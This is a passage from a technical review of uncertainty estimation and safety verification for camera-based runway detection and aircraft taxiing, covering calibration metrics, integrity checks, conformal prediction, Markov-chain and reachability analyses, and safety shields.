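A value of 0.06 means that the predicted deviation is off by 6% on average across the groups. This measure doesn't catch the constant prediction either, because all the groups would then have the same predicted deviation and roughly the same errors. Catching it requires checking whether points with larger predicted uncertainty have larger errors, and Klushyn and colleagues also propose a ranking score for this.

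### What the 2025 system achieved

Valentin and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset of runway images for landing, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. They compared the soft argmax with the conventional design, in which fully connected layers output the coordinates directly:

| Network | Mean pixel error, conventional output | Mean pixel error, soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
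| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

The last row makes the gain look larger than it is, because the conventional EfficientNet evidently didn't train well. The improvement from 1.46 to 0.80 is a fairer measure. All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

The researchers tested calibration on the ResNet18 version. Its typical predicted deviation was about 1 pixel, and its calibration curve was close to the diagonal but on the overconfident side. They suggest raising every deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the errors are normally distributed and the deviations need that increase, an uncorrected 95% interval contains the true value about 90% of the time. This is similar to the 91% that Asaadi and colleagues found for their two-deviation band in 2019.

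These figures probably make the system look better than it is. Valentin and colleagues chose the validation images at random from LARD's training set, so the same runway could appear in both training and validation. That set contains only synthetic images, and they call for tests on real ones. They also cropped each image around the labelled runway, whereas a real system would need a detector to find it.

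### Checking the corners against each other

A network that estimates its own uncertainty can give a wrong answer with low uncertainty on unfamiliar images. Valentin and colleagues therefore adapted a check from satellite navigation called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*. A satellite receiver usually has more signals than it needs to calculate a position. If one satellite's clock jumps, no position fits all the signals, which reveals the fault.

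For landing, the software finds the pose that best fits the corners, giving less weight to those with large predicted deviations. It then calculates where the camera should see the corners from that pose. The gaps between these positions and the network's estimates are the residuals *r*. The test statistic adds up their squares, each divided by the predicted variance:

*T* = Σ *r*ᵢ²/*σ*ᵢ².

If the network's errors follow the predicted distributions, *T* follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends on how much spare information there is. Four corners provide eight coordinates, and a pose has six parameters, three for position and three for orientation. That leaves two degrees of freedom. With two, the chance that *T* exceeds a limit *t* is exp(−*t*/2). Setting this to one in a thousand gives

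*t* = −2 ln 0.001 = 13.8.

If every predicted deviation is 1 pixel and the best pose leaves a gap of half a pixel in each of the eight coordinates, *T* is 2 and the software accepts the image. If the gaps are 2 pixels, *T* is 32 and the software rejects it.

A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is high for a camera taking 30 images a second, because it means a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. If the predicted deviations are too small and need the 20% correction, the rate rises about eightfold, to one alarm every four seconds. Deviations that are too large cause fewer false alarms but let more faults through. Valentin and colleagues say this too, but then recommend slight underconfidence, saying it keeps the check sensitive, which contradicts their explanation.

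The paper doesn't state a false-alarm rate. Its text describes choosing a limit from the chi-square distribution, as above, but its printed algorithm calculates the probability density at *T* and rejects the image if the density is *above* a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at *T* = 0, so this rule would reject the images that fit best. This is presumably a mistake, and comparing *T* with the limit directly avoids it.

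The values of *T* on ordinary validation images closely matched the chi-square distribution. The researchers then simulated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The faulty cases were clearly separated from the normal ones.

### Errors that fit together

The same check can miss a large error if the wrong corners are consistent with each other. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size and the network marks all four corners of the wrong one. Some pose fits those corners almost perfectly, so *T* is small, but the calculated position is off by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the check works less well as the corners' errors become more strongly correlated, and that it can fail completely when the correlation is perfect.

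Two bad corners are too many for the check. Three corners contain six coordinates, just enough to determine a pose, so the check only tests whether the fourth corner agrees with the other three. Even when only one corner is bad, the check can't identify it, because leaving out any one of the four removes the disagreement.

Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculated how much harm an undetected fault can do. A *protection level* is a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if the check has missed a fault. If it is larger than the operation allows, the aircraft must navigate by other means. For each direction the bound is

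PL = *g* × *λ* + *k* × *σ*.

Here *g* is the position error per unit of residual caused by the worst single-corner fault, and *λ* is the largest residual such a fault can produce with a non-negligible chance of passing the check. The second part covers ordinary noise, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the position and *k* is a multiplier from the normal distribution. In their main example, the allowed false alarm rate is one in 100,000, which raises the limit on *T* from 13.8 to 23. From their settings, I estimate that *λ* is then about 7, so a fault can shift the residual by nearly seven standard deviations before the check is sufficiently certain to catch it.

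The simulated runway was 50 m wide and 3 km long, with an error of 1 pixel in each coordinate. At 2 km from the runway, the protection level was more than 700 m along the track and between 24 and 52 m sideways and vertically. A sideways bound of that size is too large to be useful on a runway that extends only 25 m either side of its centreline. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the bounds fell to less than 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically. Using 30 points along the runway's edges instead of four corners also reduced the along-track bound at 1 km, from over 400 m to under 26 m.

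These bounds depend on how often the network misplaces a corner badly. Nobody has fault records for runway networks comparable to the years of records satellite operators have, so Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assumed one fault per 10,000 corners and that faults are independent. Two corners then fail together in about 6 of every 100 million images, which is negligible against a total risk budget of one in 100,000. But independence is doubtful, because one patch of glare can hide two corners. If a second corner failed in just one of every ten images with a fault, double faults would occur in 4 of every 100,000 images, four times the budget.

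### Adding uncertainty to a finished network

A manufacturer that has already validated a network may not want to retrain it to get uncertainty estimates. Klushyn and colleagues work with YOLO-Pose models, which are fast networks that find objects and their characteristic points in a single pass. They freeze the trained network, so its predicted points stay the same, and add small output layers that predict a 2 by 2 covariance matrix for each point. The matrix describes an ellipse, so the uncertainty can be larger along the runway's edge than across it.

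The researchers train the added layers with the same kind of loss as in the 2025 system, giving extra weight to small objects and to detections that the software is likely to keep. Without the extra weight on small objects, their uncertainty estimates were less reliable, which matters because a distant runway covers few pixels. After training, the researchers rescale the covariances on separate images, using one factor for each type of point.

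Normal distributions often fit the errors of YOLO-Pose models poorly because, under the usual training loss, very large errors have little effect on the network's weights. In suitable units, the effect of an error *r* is proportional to *r* exp(−*r*²/2), so an error of 4 has about 450 times less effect than an error of 1. Training therefore leaves some large errors uncorrected, and the heavier tails of a Student-t distribution can account for them.

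Klushyn and colleagues tested this on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, where the points are people's joints. For the larger of two versions of one model, the results were:

| Calibration | Average coverage error | ENCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.154 |
| Rescaled normal distribution | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| Student-t distribution | 0.002 | 0.077 |

Rescaling the normal distribution nearly halved the ENCE but more than doubled the coverage error. A few very large errors raise the variance, and a normal distribution wide enough to match it is too wide for the many small errors. An engineer who looked at only one measure could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

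The landing tests used more than a million real images from onboard cameras, taken by day, at dusk, at dawn and at night. The normal distribution fitted well here, perhaps because runways vary less than people do. The evidence is hard to check because the dataset belongs to the company and the paper shows the landing calibration only in plots. The added layers increased the small model's time per image only slightly, from 20.7 to 23.9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

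### From pixels to metres

The aircraft needs an uncertainty in metres. Klushyn and colleagues get it by *linearisation*, which treats the relation between position and pixels as a straight line near the estimated position. If *J* is the matrix of how many pixels each coordinate moves per metre of aircraft movement, and Σ_y contains the pixel covariances, the covariance of the position is approximately

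Σ_t ≈ (*J*ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ *J*)⁻¹.

In Beyer Bruvik and colleagues' simulation, moving the camera 1 m sideways shifts a corner 1 km away by about 7.4 pixels in the image and a corner 4 km away by about 1.8 pixels. If there are two corners at each distance, each with an error of 1 pixel, and the rest of the pose is known exactly, the standard deviation of the sideways position is 1/√(2 × 7.4² + 2 × 1.8²) m, or about 9 cm.

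*Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compares linearisation with two slower methods, one of which repeatedly solves for the pose with randomly disturbed points. Linearisation was much faster and could give sharp, well-calibrated results, but it was overconfident in some situations. Adding a Kalman filter during the approach improved sharpness by 50%, and the estimates stayed calibrated on average.

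Klushyn and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimates were less accurate in metres than in pixels. They attribute this to the linear approximation at long range, where small pixel errors have large effects, and to the assumption that the camera's mounting and optics are known perfectly. If the camera points slightly to one side of where the software assumes, better pixel uncertainties can't remove the resulting error. Good calibration in the image is therefore not enough to support a claim about the aircraft's position.

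They also propose discarding points whose predicted uncertainty is too large. This conflicts with the integrity check. If the software discards one of four corners, the remaining six coordinates determine the six parameters exactly, so *T* is always zero and the check can't detect anything. An independent source of orientation solves this too, because three corners then leave three degrees of freedom.

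The network failed on several images of Charlotte airport in fog, which were unlike its training data, and its predicted covariances didn't consistently reveal the failures. Klushyn and colleagues say that uncertainty learned from familiar images doesn't account for unfamiliar ones. A Kalman filter that used those covariances would give the bad position estimates too much weight.

### A broader set of runways

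*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the landing dataset to cover more kinds of images. The first version took its synthetic images only from Google Earth and included only airports with one runway. The new one has about 110,000 images of 260 major airports, taken from three sources based on satellite imagery and two flight simulators. Half of the airports are for training and half for testing, so a network can't score well by recognising a runway it has already seen.

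The dataset's operational design domain covers aircraft between 6,000 m and 280 m from the runway threshold, within 3 degrees either side of the centreline and on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. The permitted ranges of roll and yaw narrow as the aircraft gets closer. The weather is always good, because the satellite sources can't show clouds or fog.

The same runway corner can appear several metres apart in two sources, so sharing one set of coordinates between them would make the labels inaccurate. The researchers therefore calculated separate coordinates for each source by placing a virtual camera above each runway end and using a detector to find the painted threshold markings.

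They then trained detectors on different combinations of sources. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane and badly on the other sources, and training on all five sources gave the best average result. The taxiing experiments of 2019 and 2020 also used a single simulator, so their error models may have learned the simulator's peculiarities along with the network's.

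Another experiment tested detectors on runways just outside the domain. A detector trained without these runways as targets still found 4,632 of the 8,178, and one trained with them found 7,808. The second detector scored lower inside the domain, at least partly because the scoring counted its correct detections outside the domain as false alarms. Bougacha and colleagues tested only runway detection, not corner positions or uncertainty, so their results show how well detection generalizes to new images but not whether an uncertainty estimate would indicate when it fails.

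### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors. An engineer runs the network on, say, 99 calibration images that it hasn't trained on and sorts the errors by size. For a 90% interval, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If a new image is *exchangeable* with the calibration images, meaning that any order of the 100 images is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore falls within the margin at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the margin will then be wide.

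Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction to the boxes that detectors draw around runways in LARD. The next stage uses only the part of the image inside the box, so a box that cuts off a corner of the runway can cause an error in the pose estimate. The detectors scored very well on the usual measure of overlap, but very few of their original boxes contained the whole runway. The researchers enlarged each side by a margin, aiming for 70% of boxes to contain the whole runway. Between 74% and 77% did, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels.

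The results exceeded the target mainly because the method cautiously divides the permitted 30% of failures equally among the box's four sides, so each side may fail in only 7.5% of cases. One image often causes failures on several sides at once, so fewer images fail overall than this division assumes.

Aviation needs much stricter targets than 70%, and these require a lot of data. When the allowed failures are divided among the four sides, a failure rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 3,999 calibration images, and one in 100,000 requires about 400,000. As in the taxiing tests, consecutive frames from the same run don't count as separate images.

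The guarantee is also only an average over all images. If one calibration image in nine came from dusk, a 90% interval could contain the truth 95% of the time at noon and 50% at dusk. If the aircraft then lands only at dusk, its images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes two remedies. One gives more weight to calibration images that resemble those in operation, but it requires an estimate of how much more common such images have become. The other adjusts the margins during operation, which requires learning the true answers soon afterwards.

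### Comparing the methods

Two other common methods estimate uncertainty from how much several predictions for the same image differ. An *ensemble* gets these predictions from several networks trained from different random starting points. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets them from one network, run many times with some of its units randomly switched off each time. Both are meant to capture the uncertainty that comes from gaps in the training data, which a network's own predicted deviation doesn't reliably capture.

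| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption | Guarantee | Under dataset shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process on network features | Fitting grows with the cube of the sample size; no retraining | The covariance function suits the errors | Correct probabilities only if the model is right | Widens if the features look unfamiliar, up to a ceiling |
| Deviation predicted by the network | A small added layer | New images resemble the training images | None | Can be confidently wrong |
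| Ensemble | Training and running several networks | Networks disagree where data are missing | None | Usually the best record |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many runs per image | Random switching imitates uncertainty about the weights | None | Often too narrow |
| Conformal prediction | A calibration set | New images are exchangeable with it | Average coverage at the chosen level | The guarantee lapses |

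The findings on ensembles and dropout come from research outside aviation. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a large evaluation in which ensembles consistently outperformed other methods under dataset shift, and reports that dropout underestimates the uncertainty from missing data. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a similar account, and describes Gaussian processes as well calibrated on small and medium datasets but less reliable under shift. The title of *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026), which compares six methods for regression, suggests that such rankings deserve some caution.

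Conformal prediction can also be combined with the Gaussian process by dividing each calibration error by its predicted deviation before sorting. If 95% of the calibration errors are within 2.5 predicted deviations, the interval is ±0.75 m for an image with a predicted deviation of 0.3 m and ±1.25 m for one with 0.5 m. This scaling would have corrected the 2019 error model's narrow two-deviation band on familiar images while keeping its wider intervals on unfamiliar ones. The intervals would still widen in fog, but there would be no guarantee that they widened enough.

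No published study seems to compare all these methods with a Gaussian process on the same landing images. Zouzou and colleagues prefer conformal prediction to ensembles and dropout because it leaves training unchanged and offers a guarantee, but they don't test the alternatives. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies several kinds of monitor to runway detection but doesn't make this comparison. The closest match is *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), which includes Gaussian processes, dropout and conformal methods but uses engineering data. Every distribution shift in that benchmark breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs.

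LARD 2.0 would make the missing comparison fairly easy to set up. Researchers could train one corner-finding network on four of the image sources, fit each uncertainty method to the same held-out airports, and test them all on the fifth source. They would need to measure coverage in metres as well as pixels and add fog from one of the flight simulators, because the published images show only good weather.

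## Calculating whether the whole aircraft stays safe

The 2020 dynamic Bayesian network learned from simulated taxi runs how perception errors affect the aircraft's movement. Other researchers have calculated these effects from explicit models of the controller and the aircraft, mostly for versions of TaxiNet.

### TaxiNet as a Markov chain

Nobody has a formula for the image a camera will record at a given position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced both the camera and the network with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the network's estimate falls into each band for each true band. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands (within 1.6 m of the centreline, and 1.6–4.8 m and 4.8–8 m away on each side) and its heading into three, then filled in the table from their 11,108 images. Of the 4,084 images taken near the centreline, for example, the network placed 84.2%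 near the centreline, 14.8% to the right of it and 1% to the left.

The controller in this model is a list of rules that turns each pair of estimates into "straight", "left" or "right". The aircraft is another list, which gives its next position and heading. Together with the confusion matrix, they form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one:

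P(*s*′ | *s*) = Σ_y *α*(*y* | *s*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *g*(*y*)).

Here *α*(*y* | *s*) is the chance that the network outputs *y* when the true state is *s*, *g*(*y*) is the controller's command, and *T* is the chance that the aircraft then moves to *s*′.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose the aircraft can be in the centre of the taxiway, at its edge or off the pavement, and the confusion matrix is:

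| True position | Network outputs "centre" | Network outputs "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 90% | 10% |
| Edge | 20% | 80% |

When the network outputs "centre", the controller keeps the aircraft going straight. When it outputs "edge", the controller steers. Steering moves an aircraft at the edge back to the centre, but it moves an aircraft at the centre to the edge. An aircraft that goes straight at the edge has a 50% chance of leaving the pavement. So in each step, an aircraft at the centre has a 10% chance of moving to the edge, and an aircraft at the edge has a 20% × 50% = 10% chance of leaving the pavement.

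An aircraft that starts at the centre has a zero chance of being off the pavement after one step, 1% after two, 2% after three and 3% after four. After 60 steps the chance is 45%. No single misreading takes the aircraft from the centre off the pavement, but over 60 steps two misreadings in a row become fairly likely.

The real model has 15 safe combinations of position and heading. Failure means going more than 8 m from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities exactly, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. They show the results only as plots, but they published the full model, so the first few steps can easily be worked out by hand. An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead continues straight in only 61% of steps, steers right in 27% and steers left in 12%.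 It has a 1% chance of having exceeded the heading limit after two steps and a 0.9% chance of having left the taxiway after three.

More than 99% of that last risk is on the right-hand side. The network correctly classifies 96% of images in which the aircraft points left, but only 52% of those in which it points right. It labels another 11% of the right-pointing images "left", so the controller may turn the aircraft further right. Average accuracy would not have revealed this difference between left and right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain it.

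The absolute numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Each turn from a straight heading moves the modelled aircraft sideways by a whole band, about 3 m, and two right turns in a row exceed the heading limit. The steps have no stated duration, so nobody can convert the results into a rate per flight hour. An aircraft 1.7 m from the line also gets the same error probabilities as one 4.7 m away, because both are in the same band.

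The confusion matrix must also represent the images the network receives in operation. The calculation assumes that the test images are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Some of the matrix's entries rest on little data. For example, only 398 images come from the far left. The network placed none of these to the right of the line, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but only for runs of up to four steps, because the calculation for longer runs exceeded a two-hour limit. To reach four steps, they left out transitions that never occurred in the data.

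### Separate models for bright and dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the same TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The researchers built a Markov chain for each kind of light and calculated the risk over two successive stretches of 20 steps:

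| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model samples the lighting conditions again at every step, as if they could change from one frame to the next. Its result is ten times too high for a bright run and far too low for a dark one.

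These figures are worst cases over the starting position. The calculation assumes that the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and assigns the remaining 10% to the most dangerous starting positions. In bright light, those positions account for at least two thirds of the 3% risk. If the aircraft is certain to start centred and straight, the risk is about 1% or less in bright light, but still at least 50% in the dark.

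The method is efficient because it summarises each stretch once. A matrix *A* contains the probabilities of moving between safe states during the stretch, and a vector *b* contains the probability of failure from each state. Two stretches in a row then have the summary

(*A*₁*A*₂, *b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂),

since the aircraft either fails in the first stretch or survives it and fails in the second. Engineers can combine the summaries in any order without recalculating them.

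If they don't know the order in advance, they can use a cruder bound. Suppose that, from any permitted spread of starting positions, the aircraft has a probability of at most *ε* of failing during a stretch and, if it survives, ends the stretch in another permitted spread. The risk of failure over *k* stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. Watson and colleagues established *ε* = 0.01 for bright light, which gives a risk of at most 9.6% over ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark, they needed *ε* = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% after two stretches. They advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so abstract.

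### Errors that last for several frames

Splitting by lighting conditions removes one shared cause of errors in neighbouring frames. Within each stretch, the model still treats the network's errors as independent from frame to frame, though a shadow or a wet patch can stay in view for seconds and cause related errors across many frames.

In the three-state example, the aircraft reaches the edge only because the network has just misread an image. If glare caused that error, the glare is probably still there in the next frame. If the network then misreads the next image 90% of the time instead of 20%, the chance of being off the pavement after two steps rises from 1% to 4.5%. Separately collected test images would produce the same confusion matrix, so the matrix can't reveal the problem.

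Dependence between misreadings can also make the true risk lower than the calculated one. If all the misreadings happened in one fifth of the taxi runs, at most 20% of runs could end off the pavement, whereas the independent model gives 45% for 60 steps. Assuming independence can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

Whether images are independent matters most for backup measures that rely on repetition. In a second version of their model, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects 17.9% of images. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and it stops trying after ten rejections in a row. If the images are independent, the chance of that is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100 million. But if fog caused the first rejection, the next nine pictures show the same fog and are likely to be rejected too.

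The same difficulty arises with cars. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, gives the example of a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, so it estimates the vehicle's speed wrongly and makes a dangerous left turn. A sequence of errors causes the hazard, but developers measure the component's errors one frame at a time. The proposed safety case therefore needs an explicit formula linking the error rate per frame to the rate of hazardous sequences. The formula can differ between conditions because rain, for instance, can affect many frames together.

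Another approach needs no probabilities for the errors. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) start from the failure states and work backwards through the controller and aircraft models, removing every network output that could lead to failure. The remaining output sequences form the *weakest assumption*, the full set that keeps the aircraft safe. In the three-state example, the network must never output "centre" at the edge. This result holds regardless of how the errors depend on each other. But the researchers consider it infeasible to prove that a real network with a real camera always satisfies such an assumption, so the method gives a precise requirement but does not show that the network meets it.

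### The worst errors within a bound

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) count the aircraft as safe only if no series of network errors within fixed bounds can push it 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds. The error may change at any instant or stay the same throughout, so the result doesn't depend on errors being independent between frames.

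The calculation gives each state a value, the smallest margin that the adversary can force:

*V*(*x*, *t*) = min over error signals of min over *τ* from *t* to *T* of (10 − |*p*(*τ*)|),

where *p* is the cross-track error in metres and *T* is the end of the 20 seconds. At time *T* the value is just the present margin. A computer then works backwards in small time steps on a grid of about a million states, finding the most harmful error at each. States with a value of zero or less are unsafe. This took at most two seconds on a graphics processor, partly because the controller is simple. It computes the turning rate as

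*u* = tan(−0.013 *p̂* − 0.44 *θ̂*),

from the estimated cross-track error *p̂* in metres and heading error *θ̂* in radians.

If the adversary keeps the errors constant, the aircraft settles parallel to the line, at the distance where the bracket in the formula is zero. That distance is the error in the cross-track estimate plus 0.59 m for every degree of heading error in the same direction. With constant errors of 4 m and 10 degrees, the aircraft would settle 9.9 m from the line, just inside the limit.

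Lin and colleagues took their bounds from the network's errors on simulated runway images. They verified that an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead stays safe for bounds containing up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds containing 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe, although controllers with other constants remained safe. Controllers that responded too strongly to cross-track error made the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway, while those that responded too strongly to heading error let it drift away even though its estimates indicated that it was aligned.

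The remaining 0.32% matters because a 20-second taxi run at ten frames a second contains 200 frames. If the large errors were independent, 47% of such runs would include at least one error outside the bounds, and the proof doesn't apply to those runs. The harm from those errors depends on whether they occur in consecutive frames, which can't be determined from a percentage of images. Within the bounds, however, the analysis is very pessimistic, because a real network's errors aren't chosen to do the most damage.

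The aircraft model is also simple. The aircraft moves at a constant 5 m/s and turns at exactly the commanded rate, with no wind or skidding.

Some researchers model the camera instead of bounding the errors. They train a network to generate runway images and join it to the controller, so verification software can analyse both as one network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes such a taxiing benchmark, whose four inputs are position, heading and two numbers that represent all other variation in the image. A proof about this combined network covers only images the generator can produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a newer generator and compares its taxiing images with held-out ones, but applies its verification procedure only to a car's emergency braking.

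### Simulating whole runs

Before these calculations, the usual approach was to search for failures in a simulator. The 2020 study by Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI, a toolkit that scores each run by how close it came to breaking the requirement. A search algorithm can use these scores to concentrate new tests where the aircraft performs badly. After about 1,200 runs with a retrained network, the algorithm was drawing 79% of its tests from the stretch of runway between 1,400 and 1,600 m, where the other runway crosses.

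Training on more images from such trouble spots raised the share of successful runs to 86%, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres at the crossing. In another attempt, the researchers continued training an existing network with added images of the crossing, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. A search like this finds failures well, but it can't show how rare they are or that none remain.

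Random simulation of complete runs can support a statistical statement. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, started a simulated TaxiNet aircraft 5 m off the centreline and 10 degrees off its heading. They wanted it to be within 1 m of the line after another 100 m, with a probability of at least 90%. To know the share of successes to within *ε*, except with probability *β*, they needed

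*N* ≥ ln(2/*β*) / (2*ε*²)

runs. With *ε* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001 this gives 381 runs, which took two hours. The aircraft missed the target, and the limit had to grow by 0.9 m, to 1.9 m, before 90% of the sampled runs met it.

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, however, a result of 90% in the sample guarantees a true probability of only 80%. The other calculation avoids this loss by using the worst result from at least 126 runs as the limit. That limit was 2.25 m, and a run has at least a 90% probability of staying within it, at 99.9% confidence.

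Each sample is a complete run, so errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, but the runs themselves must be independent and representative. Here the only variation described between runs is artificial noise added separately to every pixel, which does not resemble a shadow or fog. The method also becomes slow for rare events. Showing with the same confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million would take about 12.5 million runs without a failure, or seven and a half years at the speed of this experiment.

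Random simulations also miss failures that occur only after a particular sequence of errors. In a second case study, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a planetary rover from each starting state, with random errors. These simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found.

### Blocking unsafe commands

A *shield* is software that removes unsafe commands from the controller's options. If perception is perfect, the shield only needs a list of the commands that are safe in each state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) extends the idea to a perception network that can be wrong. It uses conformal prediction to replace the network's single state estimate with a set of possible states, then permits a command only if it is safe in every state in the set. For example, if the set contains "centre" and "far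 left", the shield blocks a left turn because it would be dangerous at the far left.

They tested this on a small simulated robot, a TurtleBot, instead of the aircraft. The test used the same division into 15 states and 5,500 images for training, calibration and testing. Requiring the sets to contain the true state more often made failures rarer, but it also made the sets larger. Larger sets more often had no command that was safe for every state in them, which left the robot stuck. At 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield. At higher coverage, it completed fewer because it got stuck so often.

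The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest. Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the overall risk only when perception is perfect and the robot never gets stuck. If each permitted command carries a risk of up to *λ*, the risk over *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − *λ*)ⁿ. With *λ* = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, this upper limit reaches 96% after 30 steps.

When perception is imperfect, the closed loop can invalidate the conformal guarantee. The researchers collected their images by placing the robot at random, but in operation the controller and the shield determine where it goes. If it spends more time where the network does badly, its images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, even if the light and the taxiway stay the same.

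In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state, because these rates don't depend on how often the aircraft visits the state. They put a confidence interval around each rate and track every probability distribution over positions that is consistent with the intervals and the network's outputs so far. The shield permits a command only if it is safe with sufficient probability under every one of these distributions. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest of their four test problems. The intervals also account only for uncertainty from limited data, so fog that was absent from the data can push the true rates outside them.

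### Different definitions of failure

The results don't form a ranking, because each study asked a different question:

| Study | What counts as failure | Run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | More than 1.5 m from the line after the first 10 s | 30 s, starting up to 8 m and 30 degrees off | 45% of runs failed with the original network |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | More than 8 m or 35 degrees off | Model steps, starting centred and straight | 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps, from the published model |
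| Watson and colleagues | More than 8 m or 35 degrees off | 40 model steps, starting centred and straight with 90% probability | 3% to 55%, depending on the light |
| Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues | More than 1 m from the line after 100 m | Starting 5 m and 10 degrees off | Target of 90% success missed |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 m or more from the line | 20 s, starting centred and straight | No failure while errors stay within the 99.68% bounds |

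An aircraft that ends 5 m from the line fails under the 1 m and 1.5 m limits but passes under the others. The studies also use different controllers, and probably different versions of the network. Running all the methods on one network with one controller, one limit and one set of starting positions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

### Error bounds from a Gaussian process

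Lin and colleagues apply the same error bounds everywhere on the runway. A Gaussian process could make the bounds depend on the aircraft's state, with allowed errors between *m*(*s*) − *kσ*(*s*) and *m*(*s*) + *kσ*(*s*), where *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation it predicts for the error in state *s*. The adversary would then have more freedom in states where the network is less accurate.

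The 2019 error model can't supply these bounds directly, because it needs an image and the reachability calculation contains only positions and headings. An engineer would have to fit a new Gaussian process with position and heading as inputs. The effects of light and weather would then become noise, whose size should also depend on position and heading. Fitting a separate model for each kind of weather would be sensible, as Watson and colleagues did for light.

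The closest published work, *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, does this for a simulated car that keeps to its lane. It uses one Gaussian process to predict the perception error and a second to predict how noisy that error is. Together they give an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The method then trains a controller together with a *barrier function*, a function of the state whose properties prove that the car can't leave the safe region as long as the ellipsoids contain the true state. If training fails, the method collects more samples where the uncertainty is too large. It can still fail if perception gives the same output for very different positions, in which case it lists the outputs responsible.

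Nobody seems to have published an equivalent for a taxiing aircraft. Lin and colleagues leave probabilistic error models to future work. *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods* (Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos, 2022) combines a Gaussian process with reachability analysis, but the Gaussian process models errors in the computed value function, not in perception.

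The hardest part would be choosing *k*. Suppose engineers accept a 1% chance that at least one of 200 frames has a cross-track estimate outside its bounds. They can then allow each frame a 0.005% chance, even if the errors are dependent, because the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the chances for each frame. For a normal distribution, this requires *k* ≈ 4.1. The predicted distribution must therefore be accurate out to four standard deviations, but in the 2019 experiment 9% of the errors were more than two standard deviations out.

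## Runtime monitors and failover

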